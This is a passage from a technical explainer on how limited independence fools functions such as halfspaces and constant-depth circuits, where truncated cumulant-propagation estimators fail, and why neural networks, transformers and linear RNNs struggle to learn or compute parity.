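| 1 if N is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N − N(N − 1)/5 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1 |

The averages of the two polynomials are 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, so under any pairwise independent distribution the probability that some key hashes to 0 lies between 0.6 and 0.84. The line reaches the upper limit because its N is always 0, 1 or 5, and the upper polynomial is exact at those values.

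The same argument works for functions of bits in general. Complexity theorists say that a distribution fools f with error ε, or ε-fools it, if the average of f under that distribution is within ε of its average over uniform bits. Every k-wise independent distribution fools a polynomial of degree k with no error at all, because each of its terms involves at most k bits. For other functions, one looks for two polynomials of degree at most k, a lower one q and an upper one r, such that

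- q(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ r(x) at every input x, and
- over uniform inputs, the average of r exceeds that of f by at most ε, and the average of q falls short of it by at most ε.

Under a k-wise independent distribution, the average of f is at most the average of r. The average of r is the same over uniform bits, so it is at most ε above the uniform average of f. The lower polynomial gives the matching lower bound. Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues (2009), in *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces*, credit this method to Bazzi and note the converse, that such polynomials must exist if every k-wise independent distribution fools f with error ε.

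No polynomials of degree below n sandwich the parity of n bits more tightly, on average, than the constants 1 and −1. An upper polynomial of degree below n has the same average over all n-bit strings as over strings with even parity. Parity is always 1 on those strings, so the average is at least 1. By the same argument with odd parity, the lower polynomial's average is at most −1.

Majority is much easier to sandwich, although no low-degree polynomial is close to it at every input. The gap between the upper and lower polynomials only has to be small on average over uniform inputs, so it can be large at rare inputs.

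### Halfspaces

A halfspace is a weighted vote that outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ for some weights and a threshold θ. Majority is the case with equal weights and θ = 0, and a single threshold unit in a neural network also computes a halfspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that k-wise independence fools every halfspace with error ε if k is at least a constant times log²(1/ε)/ε², regardless of the number of bits n.

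Their proof first handles the case where no single weight is large, so the weighted sum over uniform bits is close to Gaussian. They construct polynomials in one variable t, of degree roughly 1/ε², that closely bound the sign of t from above and below when t is Gaussian, and then substitute the weighted sum for t. If some weights are large, they set aside about 1/ε² of the largest, and k-wise independence makes the corresponding bits exactly uniform. If the remaining weights are evenly spread, the Gaussian argument works for them. Otherwise, the weights fall off so quickly that the large ones nearly always determine the sign of the sum, and pairwise independence of the remaining bits is enough to keep their weighted total small.

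The required k cannot be much smaller. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a result of Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled that if k grows more slowly than 1/(ε² log(1/ε)), some k-wise independent distribution changes the probability of a majority by more than ε. Ignoring the unknown constants, an error of 0.1 requires a k of at least about 40, and an error of 0.01 requires about 2,000. Both are far above the orders 1 to 4 that Wu and colleagues test. But these are worst cases over all k-wise independent distributions, and a much smaller k may be enough for the distribution inside a particular circuit.

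The known guarantees are weaker for combinations of halfspaces. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) shows that a k of about d⁶/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough to fool the intersection of d halfspaces, a function that outputs 1 only if all d conditions hold. For ten halfspaces and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million before logarithmic factors, though a smaller k may be enough.

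### Circuits of constant depth

The other well-studied case is AC0, the class of circuits with a constant number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the number of inputs, n. Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs, and NOT gates are not counted. Researchers have known since the 1980s that these circuits cannot compute parity. A circuit with d layers needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(d−1)) to compute it.

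In 1990, Linial and Nisan conjectured that a value of k polynomial in log m is enough for a circuit with m gates. Bazzi proved this for depth 2 in 2007, and Braverman proved it for every constant depth two years later. *Tight Bounds on The Fourier Spectrum of AC0* (Tal, 2014) gives the following values of k, up to constant factors:

| Result | Circuits | Independence k |
|---|---|---|
| Bazzi | depth 2 | log²(m/ε) |
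| Braverman | depth d | (log(m/ε))^(2d² + 7d + 3) |
| Tal | depth d | (log(m/ε))^(3d + 3) |
| Lower limit, from an example by Mansour | depth d | (log m)^(d − 1) · log(1/ε) |

Harsha and Srinivasan's *On Polynomial Approximations to AC^0* (2016) later improved the dependence on ε, giving k = (log m)^(O(d)) · log(1/ε). This bound is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent.

Tal also shows that the Fourier weight of such a circuit at degree k and above shrinks exponentially in k once k is well above (log m)^(d−1), so a low-degree polynomial approximates the circuit well on average over uniform inputs. This alone does not prove that limited independence fools the circuit, because a k-wise independent distribution may put all its probability on a tiny fraction of inputs, where the polynomial may be badly wrong.

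Braverman's *Poly logarithmic independence fools bounded depth boolean circuits* avoids this problem by combining two kinds of approximation. For any chosen distribution over inputs, Razborov and Smolensky had constructed a low-degree polynomial that equals the circuit's output on nearly all inputs but can be enormous on the rest. A slightly larger constant-depth circuit can detect the inputs where this polynomial is wrong. Braverman approximates this detecting circuit with another low-degree polynomial, which is accurate on average, and uses it to suppress the enormous values.

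A small example shows why k has to grow with both log m and log(1/ε). Suppose a circuit takes 70 bits in seven groups of ten and outputs 1 if at least one group has an odd number of 1s. Each group has 512 odd patterns, each detected by one AND gate, so the circuit needs 3,584 AND gates and one OR gate, in two layers. Over uniform bits, all seven groups are even with probability 2⁻⁷, so the output is 1 with probability 127/128. If the bits are instead drawn uniformly from the strings with an odd total number of 1s, any 69 of them are still uniform and independent, but at least one group must be odd, so the output is always 1. Even 69-wise independence therefore leaves an error of 1/128, or about 0.8%. The number of gates grows exponentially with the size of the groups, and the error shrinks exponentially as groups are added.

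These theorems describe how k grows, but they guarantee little for circuits of ordinary size. For depth 3, a million gates and ε = 0.01, Tal's formula gives a k of about 10^17 even without its constant factor, far more than any realistic number of input bits. The lower limit for the same case is about 2,600, and an estimator could not list all cumulants even up to that order.

The theorems also require the small groups of bits to be exactly uniform. *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* (2011) shows that Braverman's theorem fails if groups of k bits are only almost uniform, within the tolerance the generalised conjecture allowed. After a few layers, an estimator's low-order cumulants are usually approximations too, so the theorem would not guarantee the estimator's answer even if K were large enough.

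## When does a missing high-order term make the estimate wrong?

A truncated estimator sets every cumulant above order K to zero, although in most circuits some of them are nonzero. Whether this makes the estimate wrong depends on the rest of the circuit. Suppose a circuit computes the parity p of 100 uniform bits. The joint cumulant of the 100 bits and p is 1, but an estimator with a small K sets it to zero. If p is the output, the estimate is still correct, because the average of p is 0 and the estimator returns 0. The missing cumulant can cause an error only if a later gate combines p with another value that depends on the same bits.

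### Harmless and decisive uses of a parity

Adding p to another quantity causes no error, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even if the two are dependent. Multiplying p by another quantity can cause one. The product of two parities is the parity of the bits that occur in exactly one of them. So if a later gate multiplies p by a parity that leaves out at least one of the 100 bits, the product averages 0, and the estimator also gets 0 by multiplying the two means. But if the second parity covers exactly the same 100 bits, the product is always 1, and the estimate of 0 is off by 1.

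Programs sometimes compute the same thing twice. Suppose a circuit runs two different implementations of SHA-256 on the same random message and outputs 1 if the results match. Assuming that all 512 output bits are uniform and independent gives an estimate of 2^−256 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1, but the true probability is 1.

In a test by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, which O'Donnell analyses, omitting a high-order term can be harmless for one function but change the result for another. The test checks whether an unknown function f, with values +1 and −1, is a parity. It draws two random inputs x and y, multiplies them bit by bit to get a third input z, and accepts if f(x)·f(y) = f(z). The probability of acceptance is ½ plus half the sum of the cubes of f's Fourier coefficients.

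If f has mean 0, an estimator that treats the three outputs as independent predicts that the test accepts with probability 1/2. This is almost exactly right for a typical random function of 100 bits, because its Fourier coefficients are so small that the sum of their cubes is negligible. For the majority of three bits, the coefficients are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, so the true probability is 5/8. For a parity, the only nonzero coefficient is 1 and the test always accepts. Any two of the parity's three outputs are independent, so the error comes entirely from the joint cumulant of all three, which is 1.

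### A product computed by two routes

A small circuit shows exactly where the information gets lost. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ be independent standard Gaussian inputs, and let the circuit compute, in this order,

- a = x₁x₂ and b = x₃x₄
- c = x₁x₃ and d = x₂x₄
- p = ab and p′ = cd
- the output, pp′.

Both p and p′ equal x₁x₂x₃x₄, so the output is the square of that product. Its true average is E[x₁²]·E[x₂²]·E[x₃²]·E[x₄²] = 1.

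We can now apply Christiano and colleagues' update rules for cumulant propagation, which compute a cumulant by replacing its latest node with that node's two factors. Most of the resulting terms vanish, leaving a single chain. Changing the sign of one input does not change the input distribution, so a cumulant is zero if multiplying out its variables gives an odd power of any input. In particular, a, b, c, d, p and p′ all have mean 0, and no two of a, b, c and d are correlated.

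1. **The output.** E[pp′] = κ(p, p′) + κ(p)κ(p′). The means are 0, so the answer is the covariance κ(p, p′).
2. **Replace p′ by c and d.** κ(p, p′) = κ(c, d, p), which is of order 3. The other terms contain the mean of c or d.
3. **Replace p by a and b.** κ(c, d, p) = κ(a, b, c, d), which is of order 4. The other terms contain a mean or a covariance such as κ(a, c), and all of these are zero.
4. **Replace d by x₂ and x₄.** κ(a, b, c, d) = κ(x₂, x₄, a, b, c), which is of order 5. The sign argument removes every other term.
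5. **Replace c by x₁ and x₃.** κ(x₂, x₄, a, b, c) = κ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, a, b) + κ(x₁, x₂, a)κ(x₃, x₄, b).

The last line contains a nonzero product of lower-order cumulants. Replacing a by x₁ and x₂ shows that κ(x₁, x₂, a) is the variance of x₁ times the variance of x₂, which is 1. In the same way, κ(x₃, x₄, b) is 1. The remaining cumulant has order 6, but its true value is zero because x₁, x₂ and a are independent of x₃, x₄ and b. The sum is therefore 1.

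An estimator with K below 5 drops a cumulant it needs to get the correct value. Mean propagation multiplies two means of 0. With K = 2, the estimator sets κ(c, d, p) to zero, with K = 3 it sets κ(a, b, c, d) to zero, and with K = 4 it sets κ(x₂, x₄, a, b, c) to zero. The estimate is 0 in all four cases, and K = 5 gives the correct value, 1.

The final answer is a covariance, which every estimator with K ≥ 2 tracks. The estimator gets it wrong because an intermediate step in its computation depends on a fifth-order cumulant. With K = 4, it also tracks κ(a, b, c, d) and estimates that as 0 too, although the true value is 1. Truncating at order K can therefore also cause errors in cumulants of order K and below.

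### Why the function alone does not determine the order

Some other circuits for (x₁x₂x₃x₄)² don't need order 5. If the circuit squares p directly, K = 2 is enough, because covariance propagation has a separate rule for variances that correctly gives the variance of p as 1. If the circuit instead multiplies a and b a second time to get p′, the chain goes from κ(p, p′) to κ(a, b, p), which equals κ(a, a)κ(b, b) = 1, so K = 3 is enough.

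A third possibility is to compute fresh copies a′ = x₁x₂ and b′ = x₃x₄ from the inputs and multiply those. The estimate then depends on the order in which the circuit lists its nodes, even though that order doesn't affect what the circuit computes. If the copies come before p, the estimator breaks up p first and gets κ(a, a′)κ(b, b′) = 1, for which K = 3 is enough. If they come after p, it breaks up a′ and b′ first, which leads to κ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, p), a cumulant of order 5.

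| How the circuit gets the second factor | Lowest K that gives 1 |
|---|---|
| Uses p again | 2, by covariance propagation |
| Multiplies a and b again | 3 |
| Multiplies fresh copies of a and b, listed before p | 3 |
| Multiplies fresh copies of a and b, listed after p | 5 |
| Multiplies c and d | 5 |

If the two-route circuit takes uniform bits instead of Gaussian inputs, the steps are the same, and the estimate is 0 up to order 4 and 1 at order 5. But p and p′ are now the same parity, so pp′ is 1 on every input and has Fourier degree 0 as a function of the bits. Looking for high-degree terms in the final function would therefore not reveal the error. The difficulty comes from the intermediate values a, b, c and d, which have exactly the even-parity distribution on four bits.

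In larger circuits, the relation can first appear at a higher order. For example, a circuit might compute the parity of each row and each column of a 10 × 10 grid of uniform bits. The product of the ten row parities equals the product of the ten column parities, because both are the parity of the whole grid. But any 19 of these 20 parities are independent, so the relation among them appears only at order 20.

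When the inputs are bits, both circuits return 1 on every run, so a single sample gives the correct average. With Gaussian inputs, the two-route circuit's output has variance 3⁴ − 1 = 80, so it takes about 8,000 runs to estimate the average with a typical error of 0.1.

### Five variables out of six

The definition of each of these circuits determines the missing cumulant, but the estimator stops before computing it. Christiano and colleagues also discuss the case where one has only the lower-order statistics and must guess the rest. They consider zero a reasonable default and better than nothing, but they do not think it is the right guess.

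Their simplest example uses three variables X, Y and Z with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but the covariance of X and Z is unknown. If we set it to zero, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't have a negative average. The maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least structure beyond what is known, gives a better guess of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance and raises the estimate to 0.42.

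Christiano and colleagues say they cannot repair the corresponding failure at higher orders. Suppose we know the joint distribution of every set of five of the six variables X₁, …, X₆, but not the joint cumulant of all six. A maximum-entropy distribution exists here too, and it would give a guess for the average of X₁X₂X₃X₄X₅X₆. They don't know how to compute that guess, even approximately, without exponential running time.

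Setting a missing cumulant to zero can give an impossible estimate, as it does for six fair ±1 bits that are always equal. The joint distributions of five bits at a time are enough to establish that all six are equal, so their product must be 1. The partition formula uses the cumulants of one fair bit, which are 1 at order 2, −2 at order 4 and zero at odd orders. Six variables can be split into three pairs in 15 ways, and into a pair and a group of four in 15 ways. With the sixth-order cumulant set to zero, the estimate is 15 − 30 = −15, although the product can only be +1 or −1. The true sixth-order cumulant is 16.

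A maximum-entropy estimator would get this example right but would not help with a hidden parity. If every five of six bits are uniform and independent, the maximum-entropy distribution makes all six independent, so the estimate of their mean product is 0. That estimate is consistent with everything known about the groups of five, but it is wrong by 1 if the six bits always have even parity. To do better, the estimator needs information about the whole group, for example from the circuit that produced the bits.

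### How bias shrinks high-order terms

In many computations, high-order terms are small enough to ignore, partly because the inputs are biased. The parity of n independent bits with mean e averages eⁿ, so at e = 0.5 the parity of 20 bits averages about one in a million.

More generally, the average of a function f over such bits is the sum of f̂(S)·e^|S| over all sets S, where |S| is the number of bits in S. Each degree-50 coefficient is multiplied by e⁵⁰, which shrinks it, but there can be so many of these terms that their sum may still be significant. For example, suppose a function outputs 1 if all of 100 bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. If the bits have mean 0.9, each is +1 with probability 0.95, so the function averages 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The terms up to degree 4 sum to only about 2 × 10^−24. Mean propagation still gets the average right, because the function is a product of one factor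 per bit, (1 + xᵢ)/2, and the factors are independent.

Bias has a mixed effect when a circuit uses the same bits twice. Suppose the inputs of the two-route circuit are bits with mean 0.9. The output is still always 1, but mean propagation estimates it as 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Covariance propagation gives 0.83. It detects part of the relation at order 2 because biased inputs make a and c correlated, along with the other pairs that share an input.

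This help disappears when the bias is weaker or there are more bits. If the bits have mean 0.5, covariance propagation returns 0.05. For two routes to the parity of 100 bits with mean 0.9 that share no intermediate values, it returns about 2 × 10^−8. The correct answer is 1 in both cases. A long parity of biased bits has a small mean, so its variance is close to 1, and the variance is what matters when the circuit multiplies two copies.

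### How noise shrinks them

Random errors in the inputs can also shrink high-order terms. If each bit of x flips independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2, averaging f over the flips multiplies each Fourier term of degree k by ρᵏ. *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions* (2009) gives this operation in an equivalent form. When the flip probability is 0.05, ρ is 0.9, so a term of degree 1 keeps 90% of its size and a term of degree 50 keeps about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

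Noise in the input bits can make a missing high-order term harmless. If even parity counts as 1 and odd parity as −1, 50 bits that always have even parity have an average parity of 1, but an estimator that assumes the bits are independent predicts 0. If each bit then flips independently with probability 0.05 before the circuit reads it, the true average falls to 0.005, and the estimate of 0 is nearly right. With four bits, the average falls only to 0.66, so the error is still large.

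The same damping applies when a circuit compares f on a uniform input with f on a noisy copy of it. The average product of the two outputs is the noise stability of f, the sum of f̂(S)²·ρ^|S| over all sets S. *Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise* (2023) describes the effect on high-degree weights as geometric discounting. At ρ = 0.9, the majority function on a large number of bits has a stability of about 0.71, so its two outputs agree about 86% of the time. The parity of 50 bits has a stability of 0.005, so its two outputs agree about 50.3% of the time, barely more than by chance.

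The noise helps only if it comes between the computations of p and p′. If the bits flip before both routes read them, p and p′ are still equal and pp′ is still 1. Flipping uniform bits leaves them uniform, so the estimation problem is unchanged. Very rare errors don't help much either, since a term of degree 50 keeps about 90% of its size when the flip probability is 0.001. An ordinary digital circuit has no noise after its inputs, so it doesn't get this help.

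### Weak correlation between neurons

A similar result holds for Gaussian variables, with correlation in place of noise. The Hermite expansion of a function of a Gaussian variable is a sum of orthogonal polynomials of increasing degree. If two standard Gaussians have correlation ρ, the degree-k terms contribute to the covariance between a function of one and a function of the other in proportion to ρᵏ.

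Wu and colleagues use this to analyse the inputs to the neurons of wide random networks. At width n, the inputs to two different neurons typically have a covariance around 1/√n, while the variance of each input does not shrink as n grows. Suppose each neuron computes z³ − 3z, a Hermite polynomial of degree 3, from a standard Gaussian input z. The covariance of two outputs is then 6ρ³, where ρ is the covariance of their inputs. At width 256, ρ is typically around 1/16 for different neurons, so the covariance of their outputs is about 0.0015, while the variance of each output is 6 because ρ is 1 for a neuron paired with itself.

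An estimator that drops every term above degree 2 would replace both numbers with zero. The omission hardly matters for one pair of different neurons, but it removes the entire variance of each neuron's output. When Wu and colleagues removed their algorithm's adjustments for repeated neurons, its error no longer shrank as the networks became wider. The 1/√n figure depends on the weights being random. If two neurons have nearly the same incoming weights, ρ is close to 1 for that pair too, whatever the width.

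## Can neural networks compute such functions, and can training find them?

High-order terms mostly stay small in a network with random weights. But a network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of any number of bits exactly if it has suitable weights. Training can find such weights for parities of a few bits but usually fails for parities of many bits, unless the training data or the architecture breaks the parity into smaller steps.

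### A parity network

Let s be the number of −1s among n bits. Since s = (n − x₁ − … − xₙ)/2, a hidden unit can compute ReLU(s − j) from a weighted sum of the bits. The network outputs

1 − 2s + 4·[ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3) − …],

with one term for each whole number from 1 to n − 1. As a function of s, the output is a zigzag. It starts at 1 with slope −2, and each ReLU term changes the slope by 4, alternately up and down. The output is therefore 1 at every even s and −1 at every odd s. For n = 3 there are two ReLU terms:

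| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2s | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| 4·ReLU(s − 1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| −4·ReLU(s − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Output | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Because s is never negative, one more ReLU unit can supply the term −2s, so n units are enough. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) gives another construction with slightly more than 3n/2 units, in which a group of three units produces a spike at each even value of s.

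For large n, an estimator that treats s as Gaussian computes an average output of almost 0, even if the input bits always have even parity.

### Eight units in a plane

Gaussian inputs allow a similar construction. In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020), 2k ReLU units point in evenly spaced directions of a plane, and the network adds up their outputs with alternating signs. For k = 4, neighbouring directions are 45° apart. The four units with a plus sign point along the axes and add up to |x| + |y|, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. The four units with a minus sign point along the diagonals. Together they compute

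f(x, y) = |x| + |y| − (|x + y| + |x − y|)/√2.

If x and y are independent standard Gaussians, f is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below 4. Turning the plane by 45° swaps the plus and minus units, which reverses the sign of f, so around any circle centred on the origin, f is a sum of waves with 4, 12, 20 and so on cycles per turn. A polynomial of degree below 4 contains only waves with fewer than 4 cycles per turn, and waves with different numbers of cycles are uncorrelated.

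To find the variance of f, which has mean 0, we can square it and average each product of absolute values. The four squares average 1 each, a product from two perpendicular directions averages 2/π, and a product from directions 45° apart averages √2/π + √2/4. The total is

4 + 8/π − 8√2/π − 2√2 ≈ 0.117.

The best polynomial of degree 4 accounts for about 45% of this variance.

Suppose a later layer squares f. An estimator that keeps only the terms below degree 4 in each ReLU unit's Hermite expansion gives 0 for the average of f², because those terms cancel exactly. An estimator that computes the covariance of every pair of units exactly, which is possible for Gaussian inputs, gives 0.117.

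### Why gradients barely depend on the target

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. The gradient describes how a small change in each weight would change the average error, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples.

Suppose the target is x_S, the parity of an unknown subset S of n uniform bits. Let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) its derivative with respect to one weight. For half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

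E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[x_S·g(x)].

Only the last term depends on S, and it is the Fourier coefficient ĝ(S). The squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients add up to E[g(x)²], so their average over the possible targets is E[g(x)²]/2ⁿ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this bound for networks of any size or architecture. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about 1/33,000 of the size of g for 30 bits, and about 10^−15 of it for 100 bits. Since averaging over N examples leaves an error of around 1/√N, detecting the target at 30 bits takes roughly a billion examples.

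In one experiment, the networks had one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, which is more than enough to represent any parity of n bits. Their accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing.

Hash functions are hard targets for the same reason. If we draw a ±1-valued function h at random from a pairwise independent family, its values at different inputs are uncorrelated. The variance of E[h(x)·g(x)] over the choice of h is then E[g(x)²] divided by 2ⁿ, the number of n-bit inputs. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the analysis to almost pairwise independent families.

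These results are closely related to the statistical query model, in which a learner sees only approximate averages over the data. Individual examples contain far more information than these averages. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that Gaussian elimination finds an unknown parity in polynomial time if all labels are correct, although the version with noisy labels is believed to be hard. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can also reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs, so proving that SGD fails requires more than a bound on the average gradient.

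The alternating-sign ReLU network has a similar hardness result. In d dimensions, the plane that contains the units' directions may be any of a huge number of nearly perpendicular planes. Diakonikolas and colleagues study algorithms that learn only from approximate correlations between the target and chosen test functions. Such an algorithm needs either a number of correlations exponential in a power of d, or correlations so accurate that estimating them from data takes d^Ω(k) samples. The task is much easier when all the units have positive signs, because the target's correlations with products of two inputs then reveal the plane, whereas those correlations cancel when the signs alternate and k is at least 3.

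### One fixed parity

The results above apply to parities over an unknown subset of the bits. They do not explain why networks struggle with one fixed parity, such as the parity of all n bits, since an algorithm designed for that function could output it.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units fail to learn any fixed parity above some minimum size when trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations. The proof relies on a new result about how fast the Fourier coefficients of weighted votes decay.

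Whether training finds a parity can depend heavily on the initial weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that gradient descent learns the parity of all n bits efficiently if every initial weight is +1 or −1 at random. Adding Gaussian noise with a large enough constant standard deviation to those weights makes it fail. A likely reason is that a ReLU unit with weights of ±1 switches on according to an equally weighted majority vote. Such a vote has a sizeable coefficient even on the full set of bits, whereas a vote with unequal weights can have a much smaller one.

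Bad local minima may contribute little to the difficulty of training. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree-shaped tensor networks, which compute the parity of n bits with an XOR at each of n − 1 nodes. It rules out spurious local minima of minimum norm for this target, but from one partly trained starting point, every path that reduces the error has order at least n/2, so the error barely changes at the start of any such path.

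### Parities of a few bits

Training can find a parity of k bits out of n if k is small. Barak and colleagues trained networks on fresh random inputs labeled with such a parity, for n of 10, 20 and 30 and k of 2, 3 and 4. They tried batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and fifteen designs, which included ReLU networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with a zigzag or sine activation. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which at least a fifth of the trials reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers also learned these parities, but only with batches of 16 or more.

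The number of training steps grew roughly as n^O(k), close to the n^Ω(k) that statistical query bounds require. No statistical query method can do much better than searching through all subsets of k bits, of which there are 27,405 for n = 30 and k = 4. In a million runs, no network succeeded unusually early, as a random search sometimes would, so the networks were not finding the subset by lucky guesses.

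At the start of training, the gradient can already distinguish the bits in the parity from the others. Consider one ReLU unit with all its weights equal to 1, and let the training error be minus the product of its output and the label x_S, the parity of k bits. The gradient for weight i is then minus the average of x_S·xᵢ over all inputs, with inputs where the unit is off counted as 0. If bit i belongs to the parity, xᵢ cancels because xᵢ² = 1, leaving a Fourier coefficient on k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the coefficient is on k + 1 bits. The unit is on when most of the bits are +1, so these are half the majority function's coefficients, which shrink as the sets get larger. For n = 31 and k = 4, O'Donnell's formulas give gradients of size 0.0025 for the four relevant weights and 0.0003 for the other 27.

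Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap and show that SGD gradually amplifies it. For the all-ones starting point, the gap is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. A wider network can use less precise gradients. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that, for fixed k, a network whose size grows as n^(k−1) can identify any k-bit parity from a single gradient with a constant error tolerance. A single neuron can do this only if the gradient is accurate enough to detect the gap.

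### Why the accuracy stays flat

In most of these experiments, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified network that divides the inputs into k equal groups, computes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the k sums. The target is the parity of one bit from each group.

Suppose all weights start at 1, and let w be the weight on each relevant bit. The gradient for one relevant weight is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, so w grows at the rate w^(k−1), while the average gradient on the weights of irrelevant bits is zero. With k = 4, w = 1/√(1 − 2t) at time t, which grows without limit as t approaches 1/2. It reaches 5 after 96% of that time. If each group has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant bits, each with weight 1, can still outweigh the relevant one, and accuracy is then only about 51%. Accuracy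 is about 61% when w reaches 10, after 99% of the time.

Barak and colleagues measured how far the most changed weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew gradually during the plateau, so progress was visible in the weights but not in the error rate.

They also trained the networks on a fixed set of examples instead of fresh ones. The networks fitted these examples early but predicted new ones correctly only much later, a pattern known as grokking.

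### Inputs that give the parity away

Uniform inputs are the hardest case because the parity is uncorrelated with every smaller group of bits. If the bits are independent ±1 variables with mean 0.5, the product of three bits has covariance 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.125 ≈ 0.19 with each of them and 0 with every other bit. The subset can then be identified from simple correlations. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) proves that networks can learn parities from a suitable non-uniform input distribution, where the gradient is large on the relevant bits.

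Networks can also learn from cumulants of order 4 and above when the inputs are real numbers. In *Learning from Higher-Order Correlations, Efficiently* (2024), Székely, Bardone and colleagues trained networks to distinguish Gaussian inputs from inputs that are non-Gaussian in one hidden direction. The networks needed about d² examples for d inputs. With that many examples, methods that keep random features fixed and train only the output weights did no better than guessing.

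### Modular addition

Neural networks can learn modular addition, even though neither input alone gives any information about the output. Let c = a + b mod p, with a and b independent and uniform on 0 to p − 1. Given only a or only b, c is still uniform, but together they determine c. This is the same kind of relation as in the line modulo 5. For p = 2, c is the parity of the bits a and b.

A network can compute c with waves. For a frequency m, let A = 2πma/p and B = 2πmb/p. The network can obtain the wave of the sum from waves of the separate inputs, because

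cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B,

and sin(A + B) has a similar formula. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πm(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer if p is prime and m is not a multiple of p. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. For p = 113, the closest ones score about 0.998, and adding the scores for several frequencies widens the margin.

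Small transformers learn this task, and their training is a standard example of grokking. Barak and colleagues compare their results with Nanda and Lieberum's analysis of transformers trained on arithmetic tasks, which also found hidden progress before the abrupt improvement.

Learning is feasible here partly because the network receives each number as a single symbol, so the output depends on only two symbols, with 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. A parity of 30 bits depends on all 30 symbols jointly and has about a billion possible inputs.

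### Parity in transformers

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel. In each layer, attention heads take weighted averages over the positions, and a feedforward network processes the results. A single head with equal weights can compute the fraction of bits that are −1, and the zigzag network can turn this fraction into the parity, but it needs more units as the sequence gets longer. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) notes that parity is easy for one layer if its feedforward network can grow with n.

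A one-layer transformer with a feedforward network of fixed size cannot compute parity. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) prove this in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* using average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped. Parity on n bits has an average sensitivity of n, while that of such a transformer grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors. Majority is within this limit, at about 80 for 10,000 bits. Two layers are enough to compute parity under idealised assumptions, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer construct a four-layer transformer that avoids several impractical ones, such as position codes that depend on the length of the input.

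*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) finds that a single attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits.

Training does not reliably find a solution that works at every length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) trained transformers on counting, majority and parity tasks and tested them on longer strings. The majority models were at least 96.8% accurate on one set of longer strings in every version of the task. The counting models also generalised well, but the parity models did not.

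### Parity one bit at a time

To compute parity, a recurrent network reads the bits in order and needs to store only the parity so far. If hₜ is the parity after t bits, then hₜ = xₜ·hₜ₋₁. Keeping such a running record is called state tracking, and parity is its simplest case.

Linear recurrent networks such as Mamba, which are designed to train efficiently on long sequences, multiply their memory at each step by a factor that may depend on the input. In the original Mamba this factor is between 0 and 1. On a long run of −1s the parity keeps alternating, but multiplying by a non-negative factor cannot reverse the sign of the memory, and with finite precision the memory eventually stops tracking the parity. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and Zela, 2024) proves that finite-precision linear recurrent networks cannot solve parity if their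 transition matrices have only positive eigenvalues. Mamba and a related design, DeltaNet, could both solve it once negative values were allowed. A modified model with 1.3 billion parameters was also pretrained without instability and was competitive at language modelling.

The factor must also depend on the input, because a fixed negative factor changes the memory's sign at every step, whatever the bit is. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that a single layer must have both properties. To count modulo 3, the memory has to return to its starting point after three steps rather than two, for example by rotating 120° each time, which requires complex eigenvalues.

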